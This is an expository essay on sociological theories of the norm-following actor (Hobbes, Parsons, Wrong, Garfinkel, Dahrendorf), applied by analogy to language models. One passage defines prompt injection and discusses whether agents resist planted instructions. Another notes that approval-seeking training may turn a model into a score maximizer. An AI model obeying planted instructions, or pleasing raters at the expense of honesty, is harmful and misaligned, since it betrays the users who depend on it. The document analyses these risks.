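# Oversocialized and undersocialized conceptions of the human actor applied to language models

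## What problem do the two pictures of the human actor try to solve?

In social theory, the oversocialized and undersocialized conceptions of the human actor are two opposed models of why people act as they do. The oversocialized actor follows norms and roles absorbed while growing up, and wants other people's approval. The undersocialized actor, the *homo economicus* of economics, pursues private goals by calculation and is barely affected by social relations. The first label comes from the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1961), who complained in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* that his colleagues took the oversocialized actor for granted. Mark Granovetter (1985) added the second label in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, a critique of economics. Kaczynski (1995) used "oversocialized" in a different sense, to describe a personality type, in *Industrial Society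 and Its Future*, the manifesto of an American serial bomber.

Both pictures are answers to an older question: why do people live together in fairly stable societies when force and fraud would often get them what they want sooner? Sociologists call this the problem of order.

### Hobbes and the state of nature

Sociologists trace the question to Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who wrote during and just after the civil war of the 1640s. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people living without a government. He took them to be roughly equal, since the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody is safe, then, and everybody has some hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, become enemies. If one of them plants a field, others may band together to take the crop and perhaps the farmer's life.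 Whoever takes the field then faces the same danger from others.

Hobbes argued that people would fight even without greed. A farmer who would be content with a modest holding cannot tell which neighbours are equally content. Waiting for an attack is dangerous, so it is reasonable to strike first. Hobbes called this motive "diffidence", meaning distrust, and listed it with competition for gain and the wish for glory as the main causes of quarrel. The war that follows need not involve constant fighting. It lasts as long as people are known to be ready to fight and nothing assures them of peace. Hobbes compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody builds or farms then, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Force and fraud become "the two cardinal virtues", and nobody can call them unjust, because there is no common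 power to make laws.

Hobbes answered readers who found this too dark by pointing to their own habits. Although they had laws and armed officers to protect them, they still locked their doors at night and locked their chests against their own servants and children.

Hobbes's argument is awkward for any theory that starts from self-interest, because his people are sane and not especially wicked. They want to stay alive and to own a few comfortable things, and they choose means that serve those ends. Granovetter observes that nothing in the meaning of "self-interest" excludes force or fraud. If stealing costs less than buying, and the thief expects to get away with it, stealing serves the thief's interest better. A theorist who says that people pursue their own interest must still explain why they mostly pay their bills.

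Hobbes argued that rational people would agree to give up their right to take whatever they can, provided that others did the same. He had little faith in the agreement alone, because people break their word easily and keep it only when they fear the consequences of breaking it. He therefore thought they needed a ruler strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping the agreement. Wrong thought this was plainly inadequate as an explanation of how societies arise, but he gave Hobbes full credit for seeing the problem.

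Hobbes may not have had quite that problem in mind. *Hobbes and sociology* argues that he had the narrower aim of designing an authority that could govern the England of his day, where dealings between self-interested individuals were replacing feudal ties. On this reading, the universal question of why society is possible at all comes from his twentieth-century readers. *Leviathan* gives each side some support. In it, Hobbes derives war from passions he ascribes to mankind in general, but he points to civil war as a sign of what life without a common power would be like. Economists and sociologists went on to address the general question, which does not depend on what Hobbes intended.

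### The economists' answer: competition

Classical economics solved the problem without a frightening ruler. In a perfectly competitive market there are so many buyers and sellers that none of them can move the price. A baker who sells underweight loaves loses his customers to the baker next door. They don't have to sue him or judge his character, because they can buy their bread elsewhere. Competition makes cheating useless, whatever people think of its morality, so a society of self-interested people can be orderly under a mild government.

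In *The Structure of Social Action*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1937) said this answer rested on belief in an "automatic, self-regulating mechanism" that turned each person's pursuit of private ends into the greatest possible satisfaction for all. He treated the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer as the extreme representative of this belief, and he thought it was breaking down by the 1930s.

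This mechanism works only when buyers can detect cheating and have other sellers to turn to. Granovetter reports that economists lost confidence in this answer as they looked more closely at markets with few participants, who had already invested money or training in dealing with one another. A parts maker that has built a plant to supply one car company cannot easily switch to another customer when that company starts to bargain in bad faith.

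Even in an ideal market, walking away protects a customer from a dishonest baker but does very little against a robber. Economists mostly passed over this problem by assuming, in Granovetter's account, that people seek gain by fairly gentlemanly means. He takes the history of that assumption from the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed how writers between Hobbes and Adam Smith came to regard money-making as a calm and civilized activity that would keep wilder passions in check. But this assumes that traders already have the restraint that competition was supposed to make unnecessary.

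### Parsons's answer: people come to want what society requires

Parsons thought the fault lay in the picture of the actor. In what he called the utilitarian dilemma, he argued that a theory that starts from rational, independent people cannot both keep free choice and explain social order. The argument concerns where these people's goals come from. As *Overcoming Structure and Agency* reconstructs it, if each person freely picks their own goals, the goals are random in relation to one another. Nothing makes them fit together, and regular social life would be an accident. If the goals are not random, then on individualist premises only heredity and environment can fix them, and the person no longer chooses anything.

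The label "utilitarian" is misleading because Parsons was attacking the individualism of economic thought at large. At least one critic has complained that his description fits the actual utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, rather badly. An economist could also object to the first half of the dilemma on the grounds that people can gain from trade precisely because their goals differ. This objection is good but incomplete, because trade itself depends on solving Hobbes's problem of how to keep people from simply taking what they want.

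Parsons's solution was that people share norms, and that these norms help make up what each person wants. He found the idea in the later work of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. Durkheim had first described social rules as outside pressure, exerted through penalties such as those of the law. As Wrong summarizes Parsons's reading, Durkheim later thought that the rules also enter into people's own goals, so that people want to do what social life requires of them.

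A bakery queue can illustrate the basic terms. A *norm* is a shared standard of conduct, backed by approval and disapproval. In the queue, the norm is that customers take turns. A *role* is the conduct that others expect of someone in a given social position. The person behind the counter is expected to serve whoever came first, even if a friend is standing further back. *Socialization* is how a newcomer learns a society's norms and roles. A small girl runs to the front, her father pulls her back, some strangers frown, and after a few such mornings she waits. *Internalization* means taking in a norm so that the pressure to follow it comes from within. Twenty years later, she waits her turn in a town where nobody knows her, and the thought of pushing in makes her ashamed.

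A calculating customer may stand in the same queue as Parsons's customer, after weighing the minutes saved by pushing in against the glares from other people. The two behave alike until the glares stop mattering, for example on the last day of a holiday abroad, when only the calculating customer pushes in.

The economist James Duesenberry made the best-known joke about this contrast. In 1960 Gary Becker's *Economic Analysis of Fertility* treated children as a durable good, like cars, with couples deciding how many to have and how much to spend on each. Commenting on the paper, Duesenberry (1960) recalled telling his students that economics is all about how people make choices, while sociology "is all about why they don't have any choices to make". (Granovetter later quoted the line with "how" in place of "why".) Duesenberry said that nobody in the room, including Becker, considered himself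 free to choose between two children who went to university and four who stopped after high school. The family budget need not rule out the second plan, but for people of that education and occupation it was not a serious option.

The joke is a little unfair to Parsons, whose actors do choose. In his developed theory of 1951, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, people choose what they prefer, but their preferences conform to what society expects. Conformity becomes a lasting disposition that does not depend on its consequences, so people who have internalized society's expectations don't need outside rewards or punishments to conform.

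Stated that strongly, the theory predicts that norms change slowly, that people's beliefs about what they ought to do match what they do, and that a person who has internalized a norm follows it whether or not others are expected to. The evidence tends to contradict these predictions. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported a sharp gap between the widespread hostility to Chinese people in the United States and the tolerant behaviour he saw. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a hostile attitude is not the same as a belief about how one ought to act. Stronger evidence comes from a 1969 study of discrimination, in which Warner and DeFleur found that behaviour depended mainly on what people thought society expected of them, and less on what they themselves thought right. People also pick up new norms fairly easily when they marry or go from being students to being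 faculty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Parsons may have described moral norms, which people hold unconditionally, but not social norms in general. The 1969 result counts against internalization but fits well with the wish for approval, the other motive that Wrong found throughout the sociology of his day. Wrong's own objection to internalization was conceptual, since a person can internalize a norm and still break it and feel guilty.

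### Language models in outline

Parsons was thinking of how people are brought up. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its habits differently, though much of what it learns from is human conduct.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers have the model predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. To predict well, the model has to pick up what sort of person wrote a passage and how such a person would continue it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that one model at this stage identified a journalist from 143 words of an article that could not have been in its training text. The model has no default personality yet, but it can continue a text in the voice of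 many *personas*, or characters with stable traits. It is also awkward to use. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such quiz lists are common in its training text.

*Post-training* turns this into a usable product. Developers first train the model on example conversations with good answers written by people, then use people's ratings of replies. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank alternative replies and used the rankings to make the preferred kinds more likely. Developers now also train models on task results. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of software passes its tests, and success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. All this training produces a default persona, the *Assistant*, which each company names and gives some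 further traits. Many researchers therefore describe a language model as playing roles rather than maximizing a fixed score.

A chatbot's model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and any instructions the developer placed at the top. It has no other memory of the exchange, and ordinary use does not change the numbers inside it. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, it is normally because the surrounding software saved notes and added them to the text. Understanding AI points out that because the model continues from its own earlier replies, one out-of-character reply makes another more likely.

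A language model resembles Parsons's actor in three ways. Pretraining exposes it to the norms of a whole literate culture, training on ratings rewards it for winning approval, and the Assistant is a role in a fairly literal sense. Training on task results fits the comparison less well, because a test program rewards success rather than approval. The literature on language models does not appear to use Wrong's term, so the comparison is an extension of the sociological argument, not a finding sociologists have reported.

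Dennis Wrong regarded the oversocialized actor as a distortion of what human beings are like. A language model that plays the Assistant may be a real case of such an actor, depending on whether it follows the norms it has learned, seeks approval above all, does nothing beyond its role, and stays the same whoever is talking to it.

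## What did Dennis Wrong find missing in the norm-following actor?

Dennis Wrong, a Canadian-born sociologist who later taught at New York University, read a first version of his article to the American Sociological Association in August 1960 and published it the next year. He wrote that he had developed his view of theory in opposition to Parsons, then the leading theorist in American sociology. His criticism of the norm-following actor grew out of his objection to how sociologists used theories.

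### A theory that lost its question

Wrong opened his essay with the death of the writer Gertrude Stein, who reportedly asked what the answer was, paused, and then asked what the question was. He thought sociologists had similarly remembered the answers of earlier thinkers but forgotten their questions, so the answers had become only a technical vocabulary for events that ordinary words describe just as well. He meant questions that research can't settle, because the difficulties behind them come with having a society at all.

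Wrong split the problem of order into two questions. The first, which he called the Hobbesian question, is how individuals become willing to let norms guide them. The second, the Marxist question, is how, given that willingness, large societies keep conflicts between groups from destroying them. Other critics, including C. Wright Mills and Ralf Dahrendorf, had already attacked sociologists for answering the Marxist question with a far too harmonious picture of society, and Wrong took on the Hobbesian question.

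Sociologists answered Hobbes's question with internalized norms and the wish for approval. Wrong did not deny that both motives exist, but he objected that sociologists relied on them so completely that the question no longer made sense. He quoted a 1956 study of American business ideology by Francis Sutton and colleagues, who wrote that for a modern sociologist the opposition between individual and common interests has little relevance or is simply a mistake. Wrong remarked that a thoughtful bee would never ask how order in the hive is possible, because it could not imagine a hive without order. Sociologists had described human beings in the same way, with upbringing in place of instinct.

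The hive comparison fails because people cheat, riot and start revolutions, and they often feel that society is forcing them to do things. A theorist who explains conformity too well has to treat all of this as a series of accidents. A defender could reply that good theories often get rid of questions, just as chemists no longer ask how much phlogiston a log contains, but this behavior still needs explaining. Hobbes did better, in Wrong's view, because he treated the war of all against all as still possible after people have set up a government.

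### What internalization guarantees

Parsons had come to the idea of internalized norms through Durkheim, but by the 1950s sociologists were mostly explaining it with Sigmund Freud's theory of the mind. Freud distinguished the id, meaning a person's drives and wishes, from the superego, the conscience that a child builds from parental commands. The ego has to manage both while dealing with the outside world.

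Wrong thought sociologists had misread Freud's theory. When a Freudian says that somebody has internalized a norm, it means only that the person will feel guilty about breaking it, not that they will keep it. Their behavior depends on the strength of both their wish to break the norm and their conscience, so nobody can predict it from the norm alone.

A bookkeeper who believes that stealing is wrong might take money from the cash box and then lie awake for a week. Both the theft and the sleeplessness make sense if internalizing a norm means being liable to feel guilty for breaking it. If it meant obeying the norm, he would not have internalized this one, and his sleeplessness would be hard to explain.

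Sociologists had blurred the difference by using "internalization" as a grand word for learning or forming a habit. Wrong cited a well-regarded 1960 textbook by Harry Johnson, who wrote that people who have internalized a norm feel a need to conform, and that their conscience troubles them if they don't. Johnson overlooked people whose conscience troubles them even when they conform. Freud thought these people suffered most. According to No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, he distinguished two sources of guilt, fear of authority and fear of the superego. A child who fears only a parent is safe after giving up the forbidden act, because the parent sees only what the child does. People who fear their own conscience still feel guilty, because they know what they wanted to do.

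The social theorist Paul Kecskemeti, whom Wrong credited with first showing him the mistake, concluded from this that someone who gives in to temptation, feels guilty and then reliably relieves the guilt, such as through confession, may be better balanced than someone who has never broken a rule. Kecskemeti wanted to distinguish between what society demands, which of those demands a person accepts, what the person does, and how they feel about it afterwards.

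Wrong argued that sociologists had adopted the idea of the superego but ignored the id. Because they left out wishes that conflict with norms, they took conformity for granted and looked for a special explanation whenever someone broke a norm. They pointed to vague norms, roles with conflicting demands, or a culture in which success mattered more than honest ways of achieving it. Wrong did not dispute that such things matter, but he thought these explanations left out the temptation to break a norm, which is also present in people who keep it.

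They also leave out people who hardly have a conscience about the matter. Freud suspected that only the fear of being found out by an authority keeps many people, perhaps most, from doing wrong. The calculating customer in the bakery queue is one of them. Wrong complained that his colleagues recognized only people who had internalized the norms and a small remainder of psychopaths and children who had grown up in isolation. So they underrated how much conformity comes from coercion.

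Freud's estimate was a clinician's impression, and Wrong gave no figures to support it. Wrong's main point requires only that people sometimes break rules they sincerely accept, which is a familiar experience. It doesn't depend on Freud's estimate or on psychoanalysis.

The equation he attacked is still in use. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for institutions to govern AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), adopts Parsons's view of internalization and predicts that an agent which has genuinely internalized a norm will resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. This does not follow on Freud's account, because a norm can be active in an agent and still be overridden by a stronger influence. One successful attack therefore does not show that the norm is missing. Resistance is also weak evidence that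 the norm is present, since a simple filter can block planted instructions. *Governance by Design* is more careful about what would refute it, requiring agents to fail at all three of resisting injection, staying consistent across contexts, and telling normative pressure from other pressure.

### The acceptance-seeker

Conscience forms early and changes slowly, so it cannot explain why the same man swears with his friends on Saturday and speaks politely in church on Sunday. Sociologists explained this change in behavior by the wish for approval. Sutton and colleagues claimed that people are so sensitive to what others expect that those expectations guide everything they do. In Parsons's version, the sensitivity is mutual, and each person wins the other's approval by living up to norms they share.

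Wrong accepted the research behind this. Sociologists had found that factory workers respond more to their workmates' opinions than to purely economic incentives. They had also found that voters are influenced more by relatives and friends than by debates about the issues, and that soldiers fight better beside comrades they know, whatever they feel about their country. Each finding corrected an earlier view that had overrated another motive, such as money or patriotism. Wrong objected when sociologists combined these corrections into a general account of human nature.

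Hans Zetterberg, a Swedish-born sociologist, took the idea furthest. In 1957 he proposed that people tend to settle into whatever conduct reliably earns them the good opinion of those around them, and he considered this a strong candidate for sociology's main theorem about motivation. He added that maximizing favourable attitudes could be to sociology what maximizing profit is to economics. Zetterberg's actor compares ways of behaving and ends up with the one that others like best, much as a firm in economic theory compares the amounts it could produce and chooses the most profitable. A teacher who behaved this way would drift towards generous marking if students prized high marks and colleagues never looked at the scripts.

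This makes the oversocialized actor a maximizer. Zetterberg's actor and *homo economicus* want different things, but they choose in the same way, and either could do terrible things if doing so scored well. This matters for language models because people often contrast playing a role with maximizing a score, and an actor who plays a role to win approval is doing both.

Wrong was willing to accept Zetterberg's theorem about approval as a working assumption. Economists do not believe that people care only about money, but they get useful results by reasoning as if they did. Dahrendorf had likewise said that consensus theorists do not claim that shared values hold society together, only that assuming so yields testable claims. The assumption about approval had also been productive, giving sociologists the idea of a reference group, the people whose standards someone measures themselves by. But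 Wrong doubted that sociologists should define their subject by such a partial view. Earlier sociologists had made it one of their main tasks to expose figures like *homo economicus* and the pure power-seeker of Machiavelli's followers, and it would be ironic if their successors added another.

The two motives also conflict. When everybody around them disapproves of a norm, a person with a strong conscience sticks to it, while an acceptance-seeker drops it. Wrong saw the same contrast in the sociologist David Riesman's distinction between "inner-directed" people, who steer by standards learned early, and "other-directed" people, who take their cue from those around them. He complained that describing people as acceptance-seekers leaves out the moral person altogether. A theorist who can appeal to either motive can also explain anything after the event, citing approval if someone went along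 with the crowd and conscience if they defied it. Unless the theorist can say in advance which motive will be stronger, the explanation is nearly empty. The same problem arises in explaining the behavior of a language model whose developers train it both to be honest and to please the people who rate it.

In a footnote, Wrong took up the sociologist Robert Angell's observation that "expectation" can mean either a prediction or a demand. When Admiral Nelson signalled before the battle of Trafalgar that England expected every man to do his duty, he was making a demand. Wrong thought that this ambiguity helps to explain how norms change. Suppose the staff of an office are supposed to go home at five, but nearly everyone stays until seven. At first, people merely predict that their colleagues will stay late. After a few years, staying late has become a demand, and anyone who leaves at five looks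 lazy. Parsons had used mutual expectations to explain why societies stay the same, and Wrong suggested that they could equally explain how societies change.

### Social, but never fully socialized

The norm-following actor lacks most common human motives. Wrong listed the desire for material comfort and physical pleasure, sexual desire, and the pursuit of power. Earlier theorists had exaggerated each of these, but he did not think that was a reason to leave them out. He was interested in power mainly because people who have it can impose their own idea of what is normal and right on everyone else. When a sociologist starts from norms that everybody shares, those norms may therefore be shared only because one group won an earlier struggle for power.

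Idealists are also missing from this conception of the actor. Durkheim argued that crime is a normal part of social life, because a society that leaves room for idealists ahead of their time must also leave room for criminals who fall below its standards. A person governed completely by norms and approval could be neither an idealist nor a criminal. In Wrong's view, Durkheim saw this clearly but lacked an adequate psychology to explain it.

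Wrong looked first to the body for the source of this resistance, and he mocked colleagues who avoided the subject for fear of biological determinism. Following the psychologist John Dollard, he read Freud's drives as strong but vague urges with no fixed social goal. Upbringing shapes what becomes of these urges, much as learning a language shapes what people do with the vocal cords they need to speak. Wrong did not want to revive the idea of a natural man hidden beneath the social one, whether Rousseau's gentle savage or Hobbes's dangerous one.

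In Wrong's version of Freud, the conflict between people's drives and society arises from their social nature, not from drives that exist outside society. A small boy learns whom to love and what to want from the same adults who forbid him things. Wrong claimed that no society in history has had norms that fully matched everyone's wishes. He offered this as a reading of Freud and did not compare actual societies, and readers who distrust psychoanalysis have more reason to doubt this part of the article than any other.

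He then separated two things that sociologists call socialization. One is the passing on of a particular culture, such as that of a Norwegian fishing town. The other is becoming human at all, by acquiring distinctively human abilities through contact with other people. Everyone who has grown up among people has become human in this way, but that doesn't mean their own town's norms have moulded them completely. A girl who runs away from a strict village takes with her the ability to speak and the understanding of shame and affection that she learned there. Wrong's abstract describes a human being as "a social though never a fully socialized creature". He believed that the oversocialized actor came from confusing the two kinds of socialization. Sociologists took the fact that nobody becomes human alone to mean that people are simply what their society has made them.

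Wrong ended by warning that sociologists cannot avoid having some view of human nature, and that if they leave it unstated, they will slip into whichever view suits their theory. Those who exaggerate how stable society is, he argued, will end up picturing people as phantoms that have no body, obey their conscience and crave status.

A language model has no body, so Wrong's argument, which was about people, gives no reason to expect hunger or desire to set a chatbot against its training. If language models do stray from the norms they have learned, something else must be the cause. One candidate is the pretraining text, which was written by people who had such desires.

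### Replies and second thoughts

In 1962 the *Psychoanalytic Review* reprinted Wrong's article, followed by a reply from Parsons (1962), *Individual Autonomy and Social Pressure*. Parsons had already defended conformity in a talk reported by the Harvard Crimson (1960), where he answered writers who were worried about growing conformity in America. He said that complex social organization requires a good deal of conformity and is also a precondition of the "higher levels of freedom" that most people value. To gain these, people give up lower freedoms, such as doing as they please regardless of what society needs. For example, drivers who all stop at red lights lose the freedom to drive straight on, but they can get across the city.

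This is a good answer to anyone who thinks conformity and freedom are simply opposites, but a weaker one to Wrong. He was asking whether people stop wanting to do as they please, not defending their freedom to do so. Parsons's talk of a sacrifice suggests that they still want to, since people don't sacrifice things they have no use for.

Parsons had a better defence in his 1951 book *The Social System*, where he devoted a long chapter to deviance and traced much of it to ambivalence. An employee let down by the boss, for example, may still want to do the job well but also want to wreck it. However, Parsons thought this ambivalence begins when a relationship goes wrong, whereas Freud thought inner conflict exists even in happy families. Wrong's charge that sociologists explained deviance by special circumstances therefore still applies to Parsons, though the charge that they left out inner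 conflict is too strong in his case.

Wrong reprinted the article with a 1975 postscript in a collection of essays later reissued as Wrong (1999), *The Oversocialized Conception of Man*. In the postscript, he wrote that sociologists had almost absorbed his thesis into their conventional wisdom, although they often misrepresented it. He was rather embarrassed that one memorable phrase had brought him more attention than anything else he had written, while hardly anyone seemed to know that he had published a companion article. The phrase is still in use, as in *Reading Jeffrey C. Alexander, Part II*, which uses it to explain why Alexander, an American sociologist of culture, is as unhappy with theories that reduce action to norms as with theories that reduce it to material conditions.

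When the collection first appeared, Kirkus Reviews (1976) called the thesis "still fresh and cogent" but said the essay had not aged well. By relying on Freud, the reviewer argued, Wrong had ruled out a sociological solution to the problem he had exposed. This objection has some merit. If every person is at odds with every society, that conflict cannot explain why people break a norm more often in one town or decade than in another. Wrong had said he would not try to describe the resisting forces or explain how sociologists should study them. But the reviewer overlooked what Wrong said about fear of discovery. How closely people watch one another and how likely they are to punish what they see vary greatly between towns and decades, and sociologists can measure both.

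More recently, Kido and Takezawa addressed the "over-socialised" criticism with an evolutionary model in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*. They distinguished injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, from descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do. In their model, injunctive norms that put punishing others ahead of cooperating lead to internalization, and cooperation then evolves. They concluded that humans can be socialized into norms that benefit others. The model shows that this capacity could have evolved, but it does not measure how thoroughly norms govern people's conduct, which was the point in dispute. A society that depends on punishment also still has members who need deterring.

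The sociologist Harold Garfinkel criticized the same actor without drawing on Freud. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) called the rule-follower of sociological theory a "cultural dope", and called any theorist's actor who never has to use common-sense judgment a "judgmental dope". He sent 135 students into shops to haggle over fixed-price goods. If customers had internalized the rule that one pays the marked price, the students should have felt afraid and ashamed. Many were nervous beforehand, but those who had to haggle several times often came to enjoy it, and a good number were surprised to find that it could work and planned to do it again. This classroom exercise relied on the students' own reports, so it proves little about shoppers in general. But it suggests a source of conformity that Wrong had not considered. People may follow a rule for years because they have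 never tried to break it, and a sociologist watching them will mistake this for deep conviction.

How far Wrong and Garfinkel agree depends on how one reads Garfinkel. Lynch (2012), in *Revisiting the cultural dope*, contrasted conservative and radical readings. Conservative readers keep the sociologist's picture of society but put a more skilful and reflective person into it, which is close to what Wrong wanted. Radical readers hold that social structures themselves depend on what people do from one moment to the next, so a model of the individual has no fixed structure to fit into. Lynch favoured the radical reading and thought it posed a problem for every general model of the human being, even flattering ones, which would include Wrong's restless, embodied creature. Wrong had already argued in his article that sociologists could not do without such a model, and he asked only that they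 say which one they were using.

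## Did Dahrendorf's homo sociologicus describe a person or a scientific model?

Ralf Dahrendorf presented *homo sociologicus* as a scientific construct, comparable to the *homo economicus* of economics. *Homo Sociologicus* (Dahrendorf, 1973), the English edition of an essay the German sociologist wrote for a Cologne journal in 1958, defines the model as man in the capacity of "bearer of socially predetermined roles". Dahrendorf had therefore already stated which model of the human being he was using when Wrong asked sociologists to do so. He also feared what might happen to people if others forgot that the model was a construct.

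The essay became famous in West Germany. Röhl, in *Soziale Rollen und Gruppen*, a chapter of a textbook on the sociology of law, counts fifteen editions. Röhl also reports that the sociologist Heinrich Popitz thought it was probably the most influential work of sociological theory to appear in Germany since the war. Dahrendorf wanted to introduce readers to the concept of a social role, which the American anthropologist Ralph Linton had made a technical term in 1936.

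### What fifteen positions tell a stranger

Dahrendorf asked his readers to imagine meeting a Dr Hans Schmidt at a party. By looking at him and asking other guests, they could learn that he is German, Protestant, a husband and father, and a *Studienrat* (a teacher at an academic secondary school). He also belongs to a political party, is treasurer of a football club, plays the card game skat and drives a car. Dahrendorf listed fifteen such facts. Each describes a *social position*, a place in a network of relations that exists whether or not Schmidt fills it. If he resigned as treasurer, for example, the club would look for another.

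Dahrendorf held that every social position comes with a role, a bundle of expectations that includes some about appearance and character. A teaching text from the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, quotes his account of the main features of roles: they exist independently of any individual, society rather than any single person sets and changes what they require, and people cannot evade them without some harm to themselves.

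These expectations let a stranger who has never spoken to Schmidt predict much of what he will do. On Monday morning he will teach a class. He will set and mark tests, and meet parents who want to discuss the marks. At the end of the season he will present the football club's accounts. The stranger could say much the same about thousands of other teachers and treasurers. But the stranger cannot tell from Schmidt's positions whether he teaches well, whether he believes what he hears in church, or why he took on the club's accounts. Another man could hold the same fifteen positions and be a very different person.

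Dahrendorf found "society" too vague a name for whoever expects these things of Schmidt, so he divided it into *reference groups*. Unlike the reference groups Wrong mentioned, these are the groups a position brings its holder into contact with, and they can reward or punish him whether or not he cares about their standards. A teacher deals with pupils, parents, colleagues and superiors. He is expected to teach his pupils but not his superiors, and he decides on marks with his colleagues but not with the parents. If he is unfriendly to his colleagues, they will punish him for it, but the pupils won't.

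These groups may want incompatible things, such as when parents hope for generous marks and the school authority insists on strict ones. Schmidt's roles can also conflict with one another, such as when a party meeting falls on his child's birthday.

### Must, shall and can

Some expectations are much harder to ignore than others. Dahrendorf sorted them into three grades by the sanctions behind them, because researchers can observe sanctions.

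*Must-expectations* are enforced by law. Schmidt must obey traffic rules, must not hit his pupils, and must not steal from the club's cash box. The sanctions are purely negative, since a court will punish him for stealing but nobody will reward him for leaving the money alone.

*Shall-expectations* come mainly from organizations. A church can excommunicate a member, a party can expel one, a firm can dismiss an employee, and a professional body can strike someone off its register. Dahrendorf thought these penalties could hurt almost as much as prison. Milder penalties include warnings, transfers, slow promotion and silent ostracism.

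*Can-expectations* are vaguer and work mostly through rewards. A teacher who organizes the school play in his free time earns esteem and perhaps a better post. Nobody can demand this of him, but people who never do such things tend not to get ahead.

Rewards and punishments do not constrain people equally. In *Dahrendorf as champion of a liberal society*, Kühne (2019) quotes Dahrendorf's remark that people can do without medals, but that escaping the law, or even social disgrace, is extremely difficult in any society.

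Dahrendorf hoped that someone might one day measure the severity of sanctions, which would allow every role in a society to be classified. In the meantime he suggested judging a role's importance by how far the law enforces it. Röhl thinks this is a serious mistake. A few basic criminal prohibitions are especially binding, but how far people feel bound by most legal rules is an open question. A driver who would never steal from his club may break the speed limit every day. Dahrendorf himself admitted that special interests can use parliament to pass laws that favour them alone. Anyone who judges a role's importance by its legal protection cannot then ask whether the role deserves that protection. The three grades are still useful for sorting the pressures on Schmidt, as long as nobody assumes that the legal ones are always the strongest.

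### The physicist's table

Dahrendorf opened the essay by describing a table in two ways. Someone who wants to put down a glass finds it smooth and solid, while a physicist describes it as a "most unsolid beehive of nuclear particles". The astronomer Arthur Eddington had made this contrast famous in the 1920s. Dahrendorf observed that it seldom bothers anyone, because people treat the two tables as separate and unrelated.

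People find it harder to stay so calm when scientists study human beings. A patient carrying an X-ray of his insides may wonder whether the picture is him, but biology does little damage to his sense of being an individual. Dahrendorf remarked that nobody feels he has to defend his moustache against scientific statements about hair growth. People start to protest when scientists model them as creatures who think, feel and act. Homo sociologicus followed two other models of this kind, the economists' shopper who compares hundreds of prices before buying anything and Freud's person whose hatred may "really" be love.

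As a scientific tool, homo sociologicus needs no more justification than the physicist's model of a table. No shopper is perfectly informed, but Dahrendorf thought that economists who assume such shoppers make accurate predictions. A sociologist can likewise ignore Schmidt's private thoughts, assume that he will do what his social positions require, and test the resulting predictions. If they are accurate, the model is not undermined by leaving out the rest of Schmidt.

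The defence depends on the model predicting well, and Dahrendorf had little evidence of his own that it did. According to Crouch's *Ralf Gustav Dahrendorf* (2011), he did no empirical research after his London doctoral thesis on unskilled labour. He could point out that sociologists kept finding that they needed the concept of a role. This is some evidence that the concept is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a record of successful predictions.

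The comparison also breaks down because people may change what they do in response to what sociologists say about them, whereas a table is unaffected by what physicists believe about it. *The Localization of Sociology in Germany* (Zheng, 2021), a history of the dispute over the essay, describes this as Dahrendorf's reason for holding sociologists responsible for the effects of their ideas. A school authority that thinks of Schmidt purely as a *Studienrat* can transfer him to another town as if he were a desk, and he may come to think of himself purely as a *Studienrat* too.

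Dahrendorf's wording sometimes allowed readers to take homo sociologicus as a description of real people. He wrote that to a sociologist the individual *is* his social roles, and a hurried reader could easily miss the qualifier "to a sociologist".

### Depersonalization and the free person

Dahrendorf called society a "vexatious fact" because people cannot take a step or speak a sentence without it coming between them and the world. Zheng explains Dahrendorf's annoyance by comparing society with the theatre. An actor can drop the part when the performance ends, but Schmidt leaves the classroom only to become a husband, a father and a treasurer. The American sociologist Erving Goffman, who also compared social life to the theatre, allowed people a "backstage" where they could relax. Dahrendorf granted them private moments too, but he thought these gave them very little freedom.

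The same thought lies behind Dahrendorf's claim that socialization "invariably means depersonalization". He meant that people give up their absolute individuality and liberty to the constraint and generality of roles. The rules for teachers apply to every teacher, regardless of what is peculiar to Schmidt. To become a teacher, Schmidt has to learn these rules and make them his own reasons for acting. Dahrendorf wrote that a person who does this is "reborn" as homo sociologicus. He later agreed with Popitz that "role imposition" would be a better term than "role expectation".

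If Schmidt has been reborn in this way, it is unclear who is left to find society vexatious. Dahrendorf looked to Kant for an answer. The claim that everything happens according to laws of nature seems to contradict the claim that some things happen through freedom. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that both can be true of the same act, because the person who performs it can be considered in two ways. As part of the observable world, the person has an "empirical character", and everything he does follows from earlier causes. As he is in himself, he has an "intelligible character", which nobody can observe and to which those causes do not apply.

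Kant's example is a malicious lie that causes confusion in society. An investigator may trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a shameless temperament, and so explain it completely. People still blame the liar because they think he could have told the truth whatever his past.

Dahrendorf placed homo sociologicus on the side of the empirical character. Sociologists can explain Schmidt's conduct by his roles as thoroughly as possible without denying that he is free and responsible, because their explanations cover only his empirical character. The distinction matters most when people use a role to excuse what they did. *Homo sociologicus and the Society of Individuals* (Šubrt, 2017) cites the Czech sociologist Eduard Urbánek on people who served dictatorships and afterwards said that they had only been following orders. For a Kantian, this may correctly explain their conduct, but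 it does not excuse it. Dahrendorf had personal reasons to insist on the difference. In 1944, when he was fifteen, the Nazis sent him to a concentration camp for circulating leaflets that urged other boys not to fight in Hitler's army.

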